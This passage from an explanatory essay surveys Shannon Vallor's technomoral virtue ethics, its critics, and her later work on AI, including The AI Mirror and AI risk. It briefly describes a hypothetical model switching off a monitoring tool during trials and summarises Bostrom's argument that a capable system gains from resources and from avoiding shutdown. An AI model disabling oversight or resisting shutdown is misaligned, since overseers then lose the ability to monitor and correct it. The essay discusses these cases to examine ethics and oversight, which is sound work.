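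Vallor discusses honesty together with humility and perspective as virtues that affect how people see themselves. A man who posts about his promotion and his holidays but never his divorce gives his friends a false picture of his life without telling any lies, and after some years of this he may start to believe it himself.

Civility, for Vallor, requires citizens to deliberate together and defend their different ideas of a good life, which takes much more than good manners. One danger is the "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves and so make it look even less popular. By her standard, a pleasant feed where nobody dares to mention politics is a failure of civility. Her definition also helps answer the complaint, reported by Cruz and Plaisance, that powerful people call for civility to silence dissent. They argue that activists can be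 angry and still civil in Vallor's sense if they look for common ground with people outside their movement. Platform design is harder to settle because anonymity protects dissidents as well as people who harass others, so a real-name rule could help civility in one country and destroy it in another.

Vallor recommends studying people who have fitted social media into a healthy life, learning from their virtues, and then redesigning both habits and platforms. She holds that whether people flourish socially depends more on their habits and skills than on the technologies themselves, but she does not excuse the designers. Dellinger (2021), in *Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, quotes her description of technologies as "malleable human creations" that people can reshape if enough of them demand it. Cruz and Plaisance mention a modest example from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google,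 who suggested making phones slightly less convenient by using "do not disturb" notices more widely.

The advice to learn from people who cope well has a weakness. Some of them may have unusual self-control, while others have undemanding jobs or plenty of friends nearby. Copying their habits will not help a lonely person whose boss texts at midnight. Individual habits also do not remove companies' incentive to hold people's attention, which is a reason to treat redesigning platforms as the more important half of the recommendation.

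### Surveillance and the examined life

In her chapter on surveillance, Vallor uses the word "panoptic", which comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Cameras, phones and sensors now let companies and governments watch people in a similar way. Many people also watch themselves. Members of the Quantified Self movement, which had thousands of followers and hundreds of local groups when Vallor wrote, record their sleep, diet, moods and movements, hoping to know themselves better than they could through reflection alone.

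Vallor contrasts this with the examined life, an ideal she had already written about for a general audience in *Examined Lives* (Vallor, 2013). There she traces it to Socratic and Confucian thought, in which people examined themselves to work out how best to secure a good life for themselves and others. Data may contribute to an answer but cannot replace one. A tracker can record that Ana slept six hours and walked 9,000 steps, but not whether she let a friend down. If she checks it every evening, she may come to care most about the things it counts. She needs honesty to ask herself about the things it doesn't count, and perspective to see how much they matter.

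A driver who keeps to the speed limit only because of a surveillance camera is driving safely, but he is not choosing the act for its own sake, as Aristotle required for virtue. Apps that remind people to phone their mothers risk moral deskilling, because a son who relies on one may stop noticing when his mother would like a call. But children also start by saying thank you when a parent prompts them, and some adults may outgrow an app in the same way.

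Vallor recommends letting the ideal of the examined life guide the use of self-tracking tools. That leaves room for measurement, which can do much to support honesty. A man who sincerely believes he spends an hour a day on his phone may not examine the habit until a log shows that he spends four.

### Human enhancement

The last applied chapter deals with technologies that might change human beings themselves, such as genome editing and brain-computer interfaces. Transhumanists want to develop such enhancements aggressively, while bioconservatives object that they threaten human dignity. Vallor had entered this debate five years before the book, in *Knowing What to Wish For* (Vallor, 2011). She finds the appeals to dignity incoherent but thinks bioconservatives have a better argument available, a version of the old charge of hubris.

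Vallor argues that enhancement gives people more power to get what they wish for, but that this power benefits them only if they wish for things worth having, which takes practical wisdom. Following the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, a critic of technological mass culture, she suggests that modern people may increasingly lack that wisdom. If she is right, transhumanists are overconfident about human judgment as well as about the technology.

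In her 2016 chapter of the same title, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vallor observes that people usually discuss human enhancement as a matter of freedom, and she asks with Nietzsche what they want to be free for. The relevant virtues are humility and technomoral wisdom. She recommends that people think much more about the goals of a good human future before they decide on the technical means.

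Vallor's advice fits radical enhancement better than medicine. A couple who could spare their child a fatal inherited disease know what they want and why, without needing a theory of the human future. But parents who could choose a child's temperament would have to know which temperament makes for a good life in a world they cannot foresee. A transhumanist could still reply that even people who choose their own goals badly should not have others choose for them. Vallor's argument gives people a reason to hesitate over their own wishes, but it does not by itself show that a government would choose more wisely.

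### Objections to the list

Huff, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the twelve virtues are not all of the same kind. Honesty and courage concern particular goods and evils, such as truth and danger. Flexibility and perspective are more general, and a follower of Aristotle might call them features of every virtue. An honest person needs flexibility to know how to tell the truth to a child and to a judge, and a just person needs perspective. Huff does not think this ruins the list. The looseness makes the list less orderly as a theory, but it lets Vallor bring out aspects of good character that a tidier scheme might hide, and it suits a list that she expects others to extend.

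He proposes adding two virtues, discretion and resolve. Discretion is the disposition to share or withhold information, thoughts and feelings with regard for the audience. It becomes urgent when someone's boss, grandmother and former classmates all read the same feed. Resolve is the disposition to keep one's own moral outlook while dealing with people who hold very different views. It would balance flexibility, since a person who adjusts to everyone may lose their own moral outlook. Both proposals are sensible, and discretion seems at least as closely tied to new technology as magnanimity is.

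His more serious complaint is that the list leaves most of its content undetermined. Vallor herself writes that people have "never been less certain" what honesty looks like as a virtue. Her definition requires people to express respect for truth appropriately, but it doesn't specify what is appropriate. If Ana's agent drafts a condolence letter and she changes two sentences, the definition doesn't settle whether honesty requires her to mention the agent. Vallor's theory leaves such cases to practical wisdom. That is consistent for a virtue ethicist, but it means the list helps people who already have some judgment far more than those who lack it.

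Howard Curzer raised a different objection to the list. In *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech*, he agreed that technology requires new versions of the old virtues and proposed eight of his own, but he doubted that it makes these twelve especially necessary. Vallor replied in 2018 that a trait can be "particularly essential" either because it matters more than it did in the past or because it stands out among the traits that people need now. The virtues on her list have to meet only the second condition.

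Vallor added that some of the virtues also meet the first sense. People in one country can now damage the air, water or vaccine supply of another, and their technologies can threaten generations not yet born. Nobody in the ancient world had such power, so people today need wider empathy and a broader perspective than Aristotle's contemporaries did. This argument is persuasive, but for other virtues she has to rely on the second sense, which is easy to satisfy because almost any major virtue stands out among the traits people need now, and would have in ancient Athens too.

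Curzer also described her view of technology as "rather pessimistic". Vallor replied that a pessimist would have told people to avoid new technology, or would not have written the book at all. She had argued for better technologies, and each applied chapter discusses uses that could help people flourish. Her introduction supports this reply, since it says that to oppose technology is in some sense to oppose humanity. But in *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations*, Williams, a sympathetic reviewer, also finds passages where Vallor seems to treat the technologies as terrifying by nature, so that people can only restrain them. Her recommendations are hopeful, but they require more wisdom than she thinks most people yet have, and a reader can fairly find that discouraging.

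### Can an organisation have a character?

All twelve definitions describe individuals, but companies design the platforms, and governments and armies buy the surveillance tools and robots. In the book, Vallor asks institutions to support the virtues. She also combines justice, civility and flexibility in "global public character", her term for a set of norms and skills for acting together on problems that affect the whole planet. In her 2018 reply, she went further and conceded that making individuals wise users and consumers will not be enough, since finance, transport, defence and food production run on systems that no single person controls.

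She made this concession in answer to Don Howard, who had proposed adding civic virtues, traits that make people good members of a community that must decide and act together. He had in mind the communities that make, market, use and regulate technology. His main example is "Socratism", the habit of regularly questioning a community's aims and how it works. This questioning keeps members focused on the goods their work exists to provide, such as health in the case of medicine, and reminds them of the good of the wider society.

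At a company that makes hospital software, Socratism might mean a monthly meeting in which anyone can ask whether the latest feature helps patients or only makes billing easier. Howard wants such practices to be part of the everyday workflow and the business plan. He contrasts this with philosophers scolding the industry from outside, or companies occasionally flying in an ethics consultant.

Vallor, who was already sketching a book on the subject, welcomed the proposal and suggested two more civic virtues. Mediation is skill at mending conflicts between other people. Loyalty is an old civic virtue that would need rethinking, because it is unclear what it means to be loyal to future generations we will never meet.

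Vallor asked whether an organisation can be virtuous in its own right. If a company shows moral courage year after year, that courage may belong to the company itself, or it may be only the combined courage of its employees and executives. It is hard to attribute the virtue to the company itself because most virtue traditions require a person of good character to have the right beliefs, feelings and motives as well as the right conduct, and it is doubtful that a company feels anything. Vallor also asked whether an organisation could practise moral self-cultivation, and whether there are forms of it that only organisations can practise. She admitted that she did not know how to resolve these questions.

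Her own book offers a partial precedent, since it treats the Sangha, the Buddhist monastic community, as an exemplar that collectively inspires lay people. But monks and nuns each have their own intentions and discipline, so a community can set an example without having a mind. The same may be true of companies, and if so, much of Howard's proposal would still hold. A manager can ask whether the company's routines make it easier for staff to be honest, without having to decide whether the company itself is honest.

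A student-run technology clinic at Olin College in Massachusetts, which Graeff describes in *Good Engineering*, shows how much such routines can matter. Its founders encouraged slow deliberation and open talk about doubts, which they had found lacking in other technical settings. An anti-trafficking organisation asked one team for a program to collect images from websites known to advertise trafficked women. The students found that the organisation would share sex workers' data with the police without ensuring the women's safety. They refused to build the program, explained why in a detailed letter, and presented their decision to other students.

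Graeff calls this technomoral courage, and also credits the students with care, humility and perspective. The students later admitted that they had felt like failures because they wanted to help and had built nothing. The case supports Howard's idea that a group's habits can bring out its members' virtues. But it is a mild test of courage, since the students risked a partnership and some embarrassment, while an employee in the same position might risk her salary.

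### What a law can require and what it leaves to staff

Legislators can reduce that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the developers of the most advanced AI models. As The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days. A safety framework explains how a developer will assess and manage the gravest risks from its models. Vallor wrote her book almost a decade before this law, and the comparison that follows is not hers, but it illustrates the different roles of rules and virtues.

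Suppose a tester at one of these companies finds, two days before a release, that the new model switched off a monitoring tool in one of 300 trial runs. Her manager thinks a faulty script caused this. The framework commits the company to investigating dangerous behaviour, but somebody has to decide whether this counts. The tester needs honesty to record what she saw without softening it, and humility to admit that neither she nor her manager knows the cause. If the manager insists on going ahead, she needs courage to object. The law can protect her from retaliation for reporting a serious danger, but it cannot make her examine an odd result closely or stop colleagues who have worked for months towards the release from resenting her.

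The law also does things that good character cannot, and this matters most where good character is lacking. Outsiders who cannot inspect the tester's conscience can still compare the company's conduct with its published framework. Because the duty to publish binds careless developers as well as careful ones, a company loses less by being open about its risks.

The law leaves the developer considerable freedom to choose the tests and thresholds in its framework, so much still depends on what it includes. A company could write an undemanding framework and follow it faithfully. A company that practised Socratism would keep asking whether its framework still covered the ways its models could do serious harm, including ways nobody had thought of when the company wrote it.

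## After the book, ethics training, research centres and The AI Mirror, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Vallor, with Brian Green and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, published *Ethics in Technology Practice*, a free set of training materials for engineers and designers. It gave technology companies tools for building ethical questioning into their everyday work, as Don Howard had wanted. According to Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder and his wife, funded the project.

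### Training for engineers

The set centres on seven exercises, which Vallor explains in *Ethical Toolkit* through invented companies. Company A makes wearable health devices. Its managers hold a "risk sweep" when someone proposes a product, at the prototype and testing stages, and after release. Everyone on the team has to bring some risks to the meeting, such as wearers becoming obsessed with their readings, and managers mention useful contributions in performance reviews.

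Company B makes online games and holds "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its game has become an ethical disaster and works out how that happened. The company began holding them after an expensive flop. Staff had foreseen every problem, but the creative, technical and marketing teams communicated so badly that nobody dealt with them. Company C wants to help young autistic people in social situations. Its designers discover that they have been relying on stereotypes from films and television when they finally ask some autistic young people what they want. In the other exercises, teams compare their project with earlier cases, remind themselves what good it is meant to do, imagine how malicious people would abuse it, and arrange for feedback once it is in use.

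Vallor wants companies to repeat the exercises on a schedule because engineers strengthen their ethical judgment through habit, as her 2016 book argues in its account of moral learning. She also wants companies to give clear guidance, so that staff don't have to rely on their own differing ideas of what ethics requires. This partly answers Huff's complaint that her virtues leave too much undetermined, though the answer relies on procedures. The performance reviews have benefits, but an engineer who reports risks to impress her manager is not yet acting well for its own sake, and she may learn to report many small risks and keep quiet about the one that would stop the launch.

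X, a research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, hosted a pilot workshop that used some of the materials. Omidyar Network described its grant as an "experimental intervention", but the announcement gives no results. It is therefore evidence only that a company tried the materials, not that anyone worked differently afterwards. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What Are These Materials?* warns that a single training session, however good, cannot change an organisation's habits.

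### Google, Edinburgh and BRAID

Vallor was a visiting AI ethicist at Google from 2018 to 2020, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Shannon Vallor*. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh's *Towards a technomoral future*, she said that she had helped internal teams understand the ethical impact of AI products, and that the experience had made her own research far better. She did not say in the interview whether Google changed a product on her advice.

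She moved to Edinburgh in February 2020 to direct the new Centre for Technomoral Futures, which opened that August with money from the investment company Baillie Gifford. Her professorship is also named after the company. She now co-directs the centre. In 2022 she said its doctoral students had the most potential for long-term influence. One was already working with the university's advisory board on AI and data ethics, and another had helped produce rapid ethics reviews during the pandemic.

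Vallor also directs BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) with Ewa Luger. The programme brings arts and humanities research into the development and regulation of AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Shannon Vallor* puts its budget at £15.9 million and names her as principal investigator. *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, from the British public research funder UKRI, lists 25 fellowships by October 2026, with partners such as Microsoft, the BBC and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. The programme runs until 2029.

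BRAID's most definite claim to have changed an organisation concerns Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. Macapagal (2026), writing for the institute that hosts BRAID, reports in *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy at Ukraine's National Public Broadcasting* that BRAID-funded research influenced the strategy Suspilne's board approved in August 2026. Vallor would approve of some of the principles in Suspilne's *AI Strategy* (2026). It requires a named member of staff to answer for everything that AI helps to produce, and it intends AI tools to support employees, not replace them. But the document mentions neither BRAID nor Vallor, though it acknowledges advisers from several other broadcasters. Suspilne will judge the strategy's success by measures such as time saved, audience growth and influence on policy, which give little indication of whether its journalists exercise better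 judgment.

Other scholars have developed virtue ethics for people who design technology. Thilo Hagendorff's *AI Virtues* (2020) proposed six virtues for AI developers. The four basic ones are justice, honesty, responsibility and care. The other two, prudence and fortitude, help people keep to the basic four under psychological pressures that lead well-meaning staff to act unethically. Sorting the virtues into two levels avoids Huff's objection to Vallor's list, that it mixes traits of different kinds. Tim Gorichanaz's *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), which borrowed the subtitle of Vallor's book, connected existing research on interface design with the practices through which people cultivate virtue.

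Neither of these works measured anyone's conduct. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann came closer to a practical test in 2022, when they studied whether ethical theories help people identify the values at stake in a technology. But a designer who has identified privacy as one of those values can still sacrifice it to meet a deadline.

### AI as a mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor extends the worry about moral deskilling to systems that learn from data about people, including chatbots, recommendation feeds and programs that advise on parole. These systems find statistical patterns in what people have written, said and done, and produce new text, images or predictions that fit those patterns. Vallor thinks a chatbot gives back the appearance of human thought without thinking, much as a mirror shows a face without having one.

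Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, identifies three features of the mirror. It distorts because its data contain, as Vallor points out, too much English and too much from young white men in the Northern Hemisphere. It flatters because chatbots tend to apologise and give way when a user insists that they are wrong. It faces backwards because its patterns come from the past.

Suppose Ana's father can no longer manage alone, and she asks a chatbot whether to move him into a care home. She gets a kind and sensible answer, assembled from what people in her position have tended to write. It may help her if she treats it as a starting point. If she just follows it, she makes the usual decision and doesn't practise weighing her father's pride against his safety, so she will be a slightly worse judge of the advice next time. She may also start to see herself as a typical case. In a passage quoted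 in the magazine Comment, Vallor warns that if AI mirrors become the main way people see themselves, "whatever they miss will sink further into invisibility".

She makes a similar argument about whole societies. Following Ortega y Gasset, she holds that human beings make themselves by deciding what to become. Climate change and the loss of species require people to live in new ways, and a system that extends old patterns is a poor guide to doing so. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this her most original claim. He describes the danger that people mistake a projection of the past for an account of what is possible.

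The way people talk about AI can also weaken their self-knowledge. In her May 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes an exchange with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at a conference the year before. She asked him how a system without empathy or self-reflection could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor considers that view respectable, though mistaken or incomplete. She objected instead to measuring people by the tasks they complete. OpenAI, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and by that standard playing with a child for an afternoon does not count as intelligent behaviour.

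### Do people stay fooled?

Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor underestimates users. People misunderstood photographs at first too. Arthur Conan Doyle believed faked pictures of fairies were real, but the public eventually learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Story expects people to adjust to chatbots in a similar way.

He may well be right about the confusion, but deskilling does not depend on it. Ana can know that nobody is at the other end and still let the chatbot decide about her father, because it is late and the answer sounds reasonable. Familiarity might even make this more likely.

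Fernandez has a different reservation. A hand mirror shows only the person holding it, while a language model reflects a large part of society, so a curious user can learn from it about lives unlike her own. He cites research suggesting that some people use the internet to broaden their political reading, contrary to the common belief that it traps everyone among people who agree with them. He adds that time alone with an AI may sometimes enrich time spent with other people. He finds scholars divided on whether technology erodes the skills of citizenship, with the answer depending on the technology and the kind of politics. Vallor therefore has a plausible account of how people could become more self-absorbed, but not yet evidence that most of them do.

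Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, disputes Vallor's argument that opaque AI systems cannot take part in the "space of reasons". She borrows the phrase from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom a speaker who makes a claim must be able to justify it. A prisoner whom a program has scored as dangerous cannot argue with it, and officials who rely on the score can use it to avoid answering for their decisions. Hudson replies that whether AI systems can give reasons depends on what people choose to build, and that justifying statements sounds like something language models can do. He also mentions ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that gave its users a strong sense that it had understood them. ELIZA is a poor example, since it mostly turned people's remarks into questions and justified nothing. His main point is better, and events in mathematics have since strengthened it.

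### The mirror and mathematics

In early November 2026, an AI research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, The Quantum Insider, November 2026). The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions that an Anthropic employee recently claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. The article treats AI's achievements in mathematics as evidence of how good AI is at "mimicking human achievement". Mimicry is an odd description of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which no human had found.

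That proof counts against the broadest version of the mirror claim. According to New Books Network's description of *The AI Mirror*, AI mirrors show only "where the data say that we have already been". This is no longer true in mathematics. A defender could say that the new proof recombines old methods, but so do most proofs by people, and nobody concludes that mathematicians can't produce anything new.

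In mathematics, however, a program called a proof checker can establish that a step is wrong, whatever people have written about the subject before. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof has passed such a check. A system that can use this kind of test to correct its failed attempts is not limited to the most likely continuation of old text. No program can check whether Ana's father should stay at home, so Danaher's worry that people get little feedback on their moral judgment applies to machines as well. Vallor's warning about moral imagination therefore still holds, but the fact that AI systems learn from the past is not enough to support it. The better reason is that moral answers are hard to test.

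The proof does not affect Vallor's view that these systems feel nothing, because a proof does not require feeling. It gives more support to Hudson's objection, because a proof contains its own justification, and human experts have read and understood this one, however obscure the process that produced it. But the prisoner needs the reasons that determined his score in order to contest it, and the reasons the program prints may not be those. So AI can enter the space of reasons where the justification stands on its own, but much of Vallor's case about public decisions remains intact.

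### Existential risk and the far future

Comment quotes Vallor's view that people who warn of existential risk from AI "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity". According to Story, she argues that today's systems are not on a path to AGI, that there is no reason to think an AGI would want to dominate people, and that the fear of an AI takeover comes from colonial anxieties about power. She sees the danger in people who already undervalue judgment and care and are therefore willing to hand them to machines. Vox headlined a 2024 article *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk*, adding that it is "not the one you think". It is fair to call this risk existential, because people who could no longer direct their own future would have lost their prospects without dying out.

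She also criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Many of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, which would seem better than saving ten thousand children today with certainty. Vallor objects that on this reasoning even highly speculative dangers outweigh the most urgent claims of people alive now. She adds that it steers charitable money towards AI research, which concentrates power and worsens inequality.

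Her objection is serious when the probabilities are guesses, as her 2016 argument about opacity implies they usually are. But people can worry about AI without being longtermists. If the chance that AI will kill everyone were one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now living would be eight million. Anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to act on it without counting future people.

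The case for concern also does not require a machine that wants to dominate. A chess program has no desires, but it will still take an opponent's queen. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) Vallor criticises, argued that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Developers cannot simply write a rule against this into the system, because they train it rather than assemble it part by part. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with the AI risk researcher Nate Soares, considers whether anyone can predict the behaviour of something "grown" rather than "crafted".

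An outside assessment from October 2026 partly supports both sides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (their pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, which fits Vallor's view that takeover by present systems is not the main danger. But METR based its guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

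Vallor wrote in 2024 that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag", but two years later one of them settled a long-open conjecture. Reassurance based on AI's limited capability can become outdated, and her argument that AI "mirrors" cannot lead to dangerous general intelligence looks much weaker than it did when *The AI Mirror* came out.

Vallor's practical position is closer to Bengio's than her rhetoric suggests. In the 2024 essay, she agrees with him that putting powerful, unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governing them is urgent. The two risks may also make each other worse. If AI does become dangerous, somebody will have to notice and be willing to stop it, and people who have spent years accepting a machine's recommendations are badly prepared to do that.

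### What to use the mirror for

Vallor wants AI to take over hazardous work, tax forms and the analysis of complex systems such as the climate, and to help expose corruption. She prefers systems that do things people are bad at to systems that imitate people. One of her examples, which the reviewer in Comment found helpful, is a program that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors, so that callers still talk to a person. She also wants designers to value repair and care as highly as invention.

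Story thinks Vallor says too little about what AI in particular could contribute to self-understanding, given that memoirs, rituals and historical novels also reflect people back to themselves, each in its own way. He admires her picture of an AGI that is curious, silly and playful, unlike the cold calculators of science fiction. Hudson complains that her portrayal of technology industry leaders as villains hides how complicated some of the moral and political questions are.

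Comment's reviewer is harsher and finds many of Vallor's proposals vague to the point of banality. For example, Vallor says that people should reject uses of AI that "unjustly and irresponsibly" endanger them, but does not explain how to recognise those uses. The reviewer also asks why people should not hand unpleasant work to machines if, as Vallor writes, they are biological machines themselves. One answer, suggested by Vallor's exchange with Bengio, is that a human life contains much more than completing tasks, even if the brain computes. The reviewer would want a religious account of what else it contains, which Vallor does not offer.

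Vallor was still making the book's case in September 2025, when she gave a lecture of the same title at a church in New York. *Reflections on 'the AI mirror'* (Ferguson, 2025) describes the lecture. Before it took place, Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church published a question-and-answer piece, *The Future's Not Written* (2025), whose title sums up her reply to the image of AI as a backward-facing mirror.

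Lee, who admires the book, agrees that its recommendations sometimes lack the institutional detail that would help people carry them out. The 2018 toolkit supplies some of that detail, including who attends which meeting. But its exercises are for companies that make technology, and *The AI Mirror* is also about the hospitals, courts and families that use it. A court following Vallor would still have to decide which cases its judges should handle without the program, and how many such cases they need to stay in practice.
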